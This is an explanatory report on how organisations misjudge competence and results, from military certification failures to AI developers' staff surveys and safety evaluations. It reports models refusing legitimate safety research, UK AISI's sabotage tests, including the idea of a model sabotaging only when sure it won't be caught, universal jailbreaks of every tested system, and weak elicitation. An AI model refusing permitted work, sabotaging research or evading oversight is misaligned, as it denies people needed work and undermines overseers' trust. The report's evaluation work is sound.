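Expired certificates also do not fully explain the collisions. The Maritime Executive reported that the Fitzgerald lacked all 10 of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of 10, though the Navy objected to these findings. Military Times cautioned that nobody could directly tie the accidents to poor readiness. The Navy's reviewers found that all four ships in that year's serious accidents, which included a third collision and a grounding, held valid navigation certificates.

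That certificate was easier to get than it should have been. The assessors relied largely on checklists, and the exercises didn't cover emergencies on the bridge or the handling of nearby traffic. When they assessed the Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other parts of the ship in their comments on most of the exercises, but didn't mention the pattern in their summary. Four months later, as the Fitzgerald crossed a busy sea lane at night, the sailors in its combat information centre weren't paying attention to what the bridge was doing, though they should have been helping it track other vessels.

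The McCain had a problem with individual qualifications too. Three of the sailors on its bridge were on loan from another ship, the USS Antietam. The Navy listed two of them as qualified from the day they arrived, without requalifying them. The third had qualified on the McCain's controls within a few weeks. During the confusion before the collision, he took over the throttles and slowed one propeller shaft, not realising that the other was still set for 20 knots. This made the ship turn faster into the tanker's path. The crew believed that the steering had failed, but they had actually moved control of it from one console to another by mistake.

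More inspections would not necessarily have helped. A ship could already face up to 238 inspections, certifications and assistance visits in three years, but no independent organisation checked that the certification process kept to its standards. The U.S. Navy cancelled every RAMP in October 2017, according to its *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019). Anyone who wants to operate a ship outside the surface force's guidance must now notify a four-star fleet commander, so a senior officer at least knows about each exception.

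### Missile officers and perfect scores

Nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took proficiency exams every month, but in January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers there had cheated on them (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*). The pass mark was 90% (Raatz, 2014, *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action*), but in remarks published by the U.S. Air Force, its Secretary, Deborah Lee James, described a drive to score 100% every time. She said that the scores were in some cases the only thing that decided who got promoted.

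Even competent officers had a reason to cheat. When most candidates score close to 100%, one careless mistake can keep someone from being promoted, even though it is very weak evidence about their ability. An officer who scored 95% honestly would pass the exam but fall behind colleagues who had the answers.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the investigation implicated 100 officers, all lieutenants and captains, but could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them. The cheating may have begun in November 2011 and continued until at least November 2013. Investigators discovered it only because they were looking into illegal drugs and found test material on officers' phones. High scores could not have exposed the cheating, because everyone expected them.

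Air Force leaders gave two explanations for the cheating. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command responsible for the missiles, said it centred on four officers who sent test material by text message and photo. Three of them were also under suspicion for drugs, and he thought the cheating would probably never have happened if the Air Force had removed them earlier. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL* reports that he also blamed a culture of perfection. The investigators put more weight on the culture. Their report, which Observer-Reporter quotes, found that leaders pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for those who might fall short.

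Both explanations can be true. A few ringleaders spread the answers, and the promotion rule helps explain why so many of their colleagues went along. The investigators concluded that no commander knew about the specific forms of cheating, but the Air Force fired nine of them and let the wing commander resign.

### Army officers who certify training that was not done

In the Army, false results often come from the people who do the certifying. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) argue that dishonesty is common in the US military and that the institution encourages much of it. Both taught at the Army War College, and they based the study on discussions with groups of officers. Part of their explanation is that the Army passes down more requirements than a unit can meet but still requires a report on each one. An officer who cannot complete all the mandatory training must either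 admit this or certify training that never took place.

*Lying to Ourselves*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the study, points out that the one officer who reports less than 100% may be doing the right thing but may also destroy a career. Senior officers know that the perfect reports cannot all be true. Allen, a colleague of Wong and Gerras, writes in *Army's paradox* that falsification is so widespread that senior leaders do not trust the Army's own assessments.

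Once readers stop trusting the reports, honesty becomes even harder. If commanders assume that every unit exaggerates, they may take an honest 85% to mean 70%, so the reporting officer has to exaggerate to give the right impression.

The study used discussion groups, which are useful for learning how officers justify false reports to themselves but poorly suited to estimating how many reports are false. It therefore supports the claim that false reporting occurs and that officers regard it as normal, but it gives no error rate for correcting official figures. The same mechanism can operate in any organization where people face a requirement they cannot meet, must report whether they met it, and are penalized for saying no. An AI developer could create these conditions by requiring every evaluator to complete a long list of courses before a fixed release date.

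### Promotion on performance in the old job

An employer can measure performance accurately and still promote the wrong people. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull named this problem the Peter Principle. They argued that organisations promote people for doing their current job well, and stop promoting them when they reach a job they do badly. The idea was partly a joke, but economists have since tested it.

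The best-known test is *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, a 2019 study by Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue. They studied salespeople because firms record what each one sells, which gives a clear measure of performance before promotion. They judged managers by their subordinates' sales after the promotion. The firms were more likely to promote their best salespeople, but among those promoted, the people who had sold the most tended to make worse managers.

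Suppose a firm promotes its star sellers almost automatically but promotes an average seller only if she is obviously good at leading people. Among its managers, the former stars will then be weaker leaders on average, because the firm never asked them to show that they could lead. One would expect this pattern if firms apply a lower standard of management ability to their best sellers, so it does not mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager.

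Benson, Li and Shue acknowledge that the firms may have had a good reason to promote their top sellers. The prospect of promotion gives everyone a reason to sell more, and the extra sales might outweigh the harm from some bad management. This defence is much weaker for a safety role. If an AI developer rewards its best evaluation engineer with the power to approve releases, it may motivate the other engineers, but a poor decision about a dangerous model could harm people outside the company. Being good at building tests also doesn't show that the engineer would delay a launch because the argument for the model's safety was weak.

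### How growth dilutes experience

Rapid growth makes all of these problems more likely, because it creates senior posts faster than people gain experience. Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 staff, loses 10% of them, and ends the year with 2,000. The 900 who stayed make up 45% of the new total, so 55% of the staff have been there for less than a year. In general, if headcount multiplies by *g* in a year and a share *a* of the original staff leaves, then

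share with under a year's tenure = 1 − (1 − *a*) / *g*.

If the same company grew by only 20%, newcomers would make up 25% of its staff. The burden on experienced staff changes even more than this share. With 20% growth, there is one newcomer for every three experienced employees. When headcount doubles, there are about 1.2 newcomers for each experienced employee, and the experienced staff would have to train them, mark their practical tests and do the most difficult work themselves.

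Tenure is only a rough guide to competence. A new employee may have spent twenty years testing dangerous systems elsewhere. The formula can also make a company look more experienced than it is, because it counts time since someone joined the company rather than time in their present job. A product engineer who moves to a security team after three years counts as experienced, although she may be a beginner at security.

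### Why the same test means less with weaker candidates

A good test only partly protects a company from the effects of fast growth. For example, 90% of competent candidates might pass a test, along with 30% of the others. The table shows the results when 100 people take such a test.

| | 80 of 100 candidates are competent | 50 of 100 candidates are competent |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 72 | 45 |
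| Others who pass | 6 | 15 |
| Total who pass | 78 | 60 |
| Share of passers who are competent | 92% | 75% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but the share of certified people who are not competent rises from 8% to 25% solely because the candidates differ. A company that hires or promotes in a hurry may move from the first column towards the second without changing its test.

The drop in passes from 78 to 60 should be a warning, but a company that needs 78 evaluators before a release may respond by grading more leniently. If it still passes 45 competent people and adds 33 who are not, only 58% of those it certifies will be competent. Letting people retake the test has a similar effect. If each attempt is independent and everyone who fails gets a second try, 99% of competent candidates and 51% of the others will pass. With equal numbers of each, only 66% of those who pass will be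 competent.

Cheating and waivers are more extreme versions of the same problem. If leaked answers let incompetent candidates pass as often as competent ones, the share of competent people is the same among those who pass as among all candidates, so the test is useless. A waiver has the same effect because it lets everyone through. But a waiver leaves a record, so GAO could count the Navy's expired certificates. Nobody could have found the missile officers' cheating by counting passes.

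### Growth and departures at AI developers

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. In October he explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and had overseen the reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After three and a half years, he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

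The tenure formula helps to interpret Robinson's remark. If a company doubles in size every year, loses 10% of its staff annually, and people leave at the same rate regardless of tenure, about 6% of employees will have been there for at least three and a half years. With the same losses but 50% annual growth, the share is about 17%. It is also about 17% at a company with no growth that loses 40% of its staff each year. The remark is therefore good evidence that most of Robinson's colleagues were fairly new, but an outsider cannot tell from it how much of this was due to growth and how much to people leaving.

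Many safety staff have left. In May 2024 OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had left by late August, including co-founder John Schulman. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* describes several departures, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, also left before Robinson resigned. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers over what it called policy violations involving sensitive information.

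Those who resigned gave different reasons, or none. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not say exactly why he was leaving. People who resign in public are also not a fair sample of staff, since satisfied employees rarely write publicly about being satisfied. Still, each departure leaves a post to fill, and readers can't tell from news of a resignation whether the successor may be better or worse.

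A departure can also matter more than its effect on average tenure suggests. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that reproduces much of the essay, reports that on 10 September 2026 Robinson was advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. He left less than a month later, so anyone who took the job would have had to learn it without the person who had overseen the last 12 reports.

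Robinson mainly complained about OpenAI's pace and attitude. The company releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, a method it calls iterative deployment. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. He also complained that in three and a half years, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague who had helped to keep aircraft flying safely, run a nuclear reactor without a meltdown, or helped a financial system grow without collapsing. He wanted AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of such fields.

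This is one person's account of the people he met, and OpenAI could have employed such specialists in teams he did not know. A reactor engineer would also not automatically be good at testing language models. But people from those industries would know from experience how a temporary exception becomes permanent, and that knowledge is useful in any company that has to decide whether a model is ready for release.

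OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. In the passages Mint and The Indian Express quoted, the company answered the complaint about pace but did not address the one about experience. It could easily do so by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in other high-risk industries and in which roles.

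One incident in the essay shows how hard it is to diagnose a lack of competence from outside. Wallstreetcn recounts that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about a model's behaviour during a training run, but two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. The person on duty may not have understood the alarm, which would be a failure of individual competence. It is also possible that nobody was on duty, which would be a staffing problem, or that the person on duty understood the alarm but lacked the authority to act, which would be a management problem. A training course would not fix either of those problems.

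Robinson's criticisms do not show that OpenAI promotes people beyond their competence. A young workforce makes that more likely, but a company can grow quickly and still test people carefully before promoting them. To show that someone was promoted too soon, an outsider would need to know what the role required, when the person took it, and what they had demonstrated by then. GAO could measure the Navy's decline because the Navy had written down what each crew must do and given every certificate an expiry date. Outsiders have no comparable published standard for frontier developers.

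A developer could show how often this happens, without naming anyone, by reporting what share of its evaluators and approvers passed a practical test before starting the role, how many began under a waiver, and how long the waivers lasted. It would also have to publish the test or let an outsider examine it, because passing a test doesn't guarantee competence. The ships that had accidents in 2017 all had valid navigation certificates.

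## How well do people judge their own competence and output?

A developer without a practical test for its safety staff can still ask them how good they are. Similarly, Anthropic has surveyed its researchers about what its models can do and how much the models speed up work, and has used the answers to judge whether a model had reached a threshold. Surveys like these rely on people's ability to assess their own work. Researchers in psychology and medicine have tested this ability for decades, mostly by comparing how people rate their own skill with an outside measure of it.

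### Self-ratings and measured ability

The broadest summary of this research is *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014) by the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan. They combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many earlier studies, that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. The abilities included intelligence, language, sport and medical skills. A correlation of 0 would mean that self-ratings were unrelated to performance, and 1 would mean that they matched it perfectly. The mean correlation was 0.29, and individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

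A correlation of 0.29 makes self-ratings of little use for choosing people. If a company picked the half of its staff who rated themselves highest, about 59% of them would belong to the more able half, assuming that both self-ratings and ability follow a bell curve. Picking at random would give 50%. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because test scores and supervisors' ratings also contain errors, which weaken the measured correlation.

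Zell and Krizan also found that people were more accurate when they rated a specific skill rather than a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. Dangerous-capability testing is often none of these. An evaluator could probably give a more useful answer to "Can you find a broken tool in an agent's logs?" than to "Are you a good evaluator?"

Physicians are a closer comparison because they are highly trained and often choose their own continuing education based on what they think they need to learn. In 2006, David Davis and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that compared physicians' self-assessments with outside measures of their competence. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, seven showed a positive relationship and 13 showed little relationship, none, or an inverse one. Some of the studies found that self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled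 physicians and among the most confident. Counting comparisons is crude because it gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but the result doesn't suggest that professional training makes people good judges of their own competence.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-assessment is that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to guess how they ranked against their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it, so people who lack it also can't see their mistakes. In one experiment, the weakest students judged their earlier test results more accurately after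 a short lesson in logic.

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if weak and strong performers were equally bad at judging themselves. In a hypothetical group, people's guesses about their rank have a correlation of 0.29 with their real ranks and vary about as much as those ranks do. The average guess is the 66th percentile, because most people think they are better than average. The bottom quarter, whose real ranks average about the 12th percentile, would then guess about the 55th on average, and the top quarter, whose real ranks average about the 88th, would guess about the 77th. The weakest people would seem very overconfident and the strongest would seem modest, even though everyone in the group has equal insight.

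Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to remove this artefact in 2020. They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using statistical methods that should detect whether low scorers are especially bad at judging their own intelligence, and found little sign that they are. However, in 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths found in much larger samples that people who did badly on grammar and logic tests were also worse at telling which of their answers were right. The effect Kruger and Dunning proposed may therefore be real but smaller than their figures suggest.

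Under either explanation, weak candidates will often rate themselves above average, so an employer can't screen them out by asking how competent they are.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

A correlation shows whether people who rate themselves higher perform better, but not whether the ratings are too high overall. If every engineer overestimated her speed by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect, but the company's average estimate would still be too high. To find this error, someone has to measure the output itself.

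In early 2025, METR tested how well developers judge the effect of AI coding tools on their own speed. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most of them used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

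Nate Rush, who worked on the study, told IBM that his team couldn't yet explain this gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared a language model to a button that might solve the whole problem at once, and wrote that pressing it was much more fun than the gruelling alternative. People may assume that work takes less time when it feels easier.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The table compares the results.

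| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own these results don't prove that AI made the developers faster. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to the group without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the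 inconvenience.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took because they often did something else while an agent worked. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR wrote that recent models appear to speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial had become unreliable.

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hurts them, but not that AI slows programmers down today. Participants misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, but that figure comes from 16 people using old tools. Subtracting it from the results of a 2026 survey would assume that the error has stayed the same.

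### Faster work and more valuable work

Self-reported uplift, a worker's own estimate of how much faster AI makes them, is hard to interpret partly because "faster" can mean more than one thing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work is worth to the team). The median answer was 3 times for speed, and the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

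These answers can differ because people use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who builds a small website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and she spends a tenth of her week on it, her average speed-up for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times,

even if AI didn't help with anything else she did. Without AI she would never have built the website, so the real gain is whatever it is worth to her, which may be very little.

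METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it thought AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity and not in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

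METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, the explanation METR leans towards. But they may also have overcorrected, or had work that suited AI less well.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and it had no measurement of their work to check the answers against. According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only study that has both surveyed people and tested them in a field experiment on the same metric. METR still thinks AI companies should run surveys, because they are cheap and can cover questions that an experiment can't. It advises companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual staff.

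### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. This is a more difficult use of a staff survey than measuring productivity. The company also had tests of how well models work on their own, but Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of them, so they could no longer show the limits of its abilities.

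The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. At first, 11 people chose the answer that implied the least risk, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

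In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey with access to the questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. It considered two of the survey's weaknesses significant, one of which was the choice of answers. An employee who saw a 1% chance that the model met the threshold would have given the same answer as one who saw a 49% chance. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, which would be alarming, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

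Calibration is how well people's stated confidence matches what happens. After its 2025 trial, METR doubted that staff could accurately answer questions about how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff who hadn't spent much time with a model could estimate the most it could do with better tools.

In 2025, the trial's developers thought AI helped them more than it did, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff also overestimate AI. The developers were judging tasks they had just finished, whereas Anthropic's staff had to predict what a better-equipped model could do in someone else's job. The trial would therefore give Anthropic little support if it argued that its staff overestimate AI, so their "no" is stronger evidence than it seems.

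METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. Five out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 14% to 56%, so even the first round of answers was a very rough guide to opinion at Anthropic. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval but not corrected a mistake that most employees shared.

The survey's framing was another minor issue. Its title named the threshold, ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4), and its introduction told employees that their answers were a main input for ruling it in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who was unsure could tell what the company expected.

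METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, but Anthropic questioned only those whose answers suggested more risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying responses but not raise it.

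One of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one didn't answer.

METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report and to describe the improvements as "modest", as the survey did. It also recommended neutral wording, more participants, details of how long each had used the model, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting participants give their own percentage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this view on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

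The company had already predicted in the system card that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". As they do, the design of the survey matters more. Even a badly worded question will probably get the right answer when a model is far below a threshold, but when the model is close, the result may depend on the wording and on whose answers the company decides to check.

### The October 2026 Slack polls

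Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains since then. In October 2026, users of its most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, describes the result as "up to" 12 times, which would make 12 the maximum, not the average.

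Taken literally, an average of 12 means a typical user does in one month what would otherwise take a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mentioned the polls and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae, METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

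METR also saw internal surveys of uplift by team and interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's conclusion that the self-reports were "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This is weak evidence of a doubling, since people might report dramatic gains whether the company had sped up by half or tripled its pace.

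Anthropic does not appear to treat the figure as a measure of its progress either. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The AI safety group Redwood Research had made a similar criticism of an earlier staff survey. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey as "mostly capturing vibes", with no clear link to any particular notion of uplift. Without such a link, even the rise in reported gains is hard to interpret. Staff may really have become twice as productive since Mythos 5, or they may now use AI for more tasks that they would once have skipped.

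### Why a company speeds up less than its staff

Even if every employee's estimate were accurate, the company could still speed up much less than the poll suggests. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of that work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as time spent waiting for an experiment to finish. The first half would now take about 4 days and the second would still take 50, for a total of 54 days, so the whole project would go about 1.85 times as fast.

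In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for a few cases.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That work goes 6 times faster | 12 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.00 | 3.75 | 5 |
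| 90% | 4.00 | 5.71 | 10 |

If AI speeds up only half of the work, increasing that speedup from 6 times to 12 times makes the whole project about 8% faster. Staff could honestly report that their productivity on that half had doubled, while the company barely noticed a difference.

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic. The 1.85 is close to METR's figure only because the example assumes that AI speeds up half of the work, and nobody outside the company knows the real share. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the company keeps doing the same mix of work. The company will gain more if engineers who finish their coding early can help with the slow half, but they can't if that half is waiting for computing power.

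One bottleneck at Anthropic is people's attention. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report from inside the company that by August 2026, AI agents in interactive use were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now spend time building tools to keep track of the agents instead.

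A safety evaluator who uses agents to run 12 times as many tests may truthfully say that she produces 12 times as much, but someone still has to read the results and notice when a tool has failed. If she reads at her old pace, she can either take 12 times as long to check everything or check about a twelfth of it. Readers could not tell from her estimate of her own speed which she had chosen.

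## How closely do published model safety scores match outside tests?

A model's test score is easier to check than an employee's estimate of her own productivity, because outsiders can rerun a published test. Rerunning tests has worked well for measures of general ability. Safety results are harder to compare because outsiders usually run their own tests instead of repeating the developer's.

### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

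GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared published scores on it with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had tested that was released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
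| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

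However, the comparison could not have detected a small bias. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) of 2 to 3.2 points, so a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Without Mistral, six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1. The data are therefore consistent with both honest reporting and an average inflation of up to about 3 points.

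GPQA Diamond also measures capability, not safety. Developers want a high score on it and know that outsiders can easily check what they publish. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, and often only the developer has the questions. Epoch AI's result suggests that developers count correct answers accurately, but it isn't evidence that they design good safety tests.

### Why two scores for one model can differ

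Most published scores have no outside counterpart. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than 5%.

This looks much worse than Epoch AI's finding, but the count doesn't account for sampling error or show whether the developers' scores were higher. The parties may also have used different settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had published none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders had published about 17% of them on average. Readers who see two different scores therefore often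 can't tell whether anyone made a mistake.

A model's score can vary widely with the settings used in the test. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases when tested through the API, the interface for programmers, and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the model has standing instructions to be even-handed. An outsider who tested the API and compared the result with the claude.ai score would find a gap of about 19 percentage points, although both figures could be correct.

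### Outside tests of safety

Developers rarely promise to let outsiders repeat their safety tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication, because OpenAI commits to working with outside testers only when it decides a model needs deeper testing. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. These results show how each company's models performed on a competitor's tests, but not whether an outsider repeating the company's own tests would get the same scores.

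The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also built its own tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, for sabotage of safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as generating training data to change how an AI model behaves. In some scenarios, the assistant was working on changes to itself. It could sabotage the research by deliberately doing the work badly. Another model played the user and made up the results of any tools the assistant used.

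AISI found no sabotage, though Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, calling it inappropriate or concerning. The result supports Anthropic's general claim that its models pose little risk of sabotage, but does not confirm any particular score, because AISI used its own scenarios. Souly and colleagues also warn that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't get caught.

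Computer Weekly reports that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A developer could truthfully report that its model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test, even though an expert could get past its safeguards within hours.

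UK AISI says that its tests are not safety certificates and that it can't publish all the results because many contain sensitive material. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British institute and its American counterpart use different methods. A developer and a government tester may therefore get different results for the same model because their methods differ.

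### Weak elicitation

A published score can be numerically correct and still mislead. One cause is weak elicitation. If testers don't draw out a model's full abilities in a dangerous-capability test, the model looks safer than it is.

The way a test is run can change a model's score greatly. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes Meta cybersecurity tests on which better elicitation raised performance from 5% to 100%. The model still did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta had been wrong to think that its tests ruled them out. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

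Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes its reasoning that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. If a model has a 15% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 80% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. The 80% figure may be more relevant when an attacker can see which attempt worked, but the 15% figure is more relevant when the attacker would be caught after the first failure.

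Outside testers can make the same mistake, especially when rushed. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, evaluators often need at least 20. If a developer and a rushed outside tester both get a low score, their agreement is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

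### Refusal rates

A high refusal rate doesn't make a model safe, as the example of the person in crisis showed. According to Ryan, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* recommends that developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model that won't explain how a company can defend itself against a cyberattack will do badly on that measure, even if it scores well on refusal rate.

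Many refusal tests also consist of a single message, whereas people who want harmful information can ask for it gradually. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who disguises a romance scam as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

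Scoring whole conversations instead of individual messages can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model handles 98% of individual messages correctly. If its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 18% of ten-message conversations, which gives it a score of about 82% by conversation. The share of conversations with a mistake could be higher if users adapt their questions to the model's answers.

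### Tests before and after safeguards

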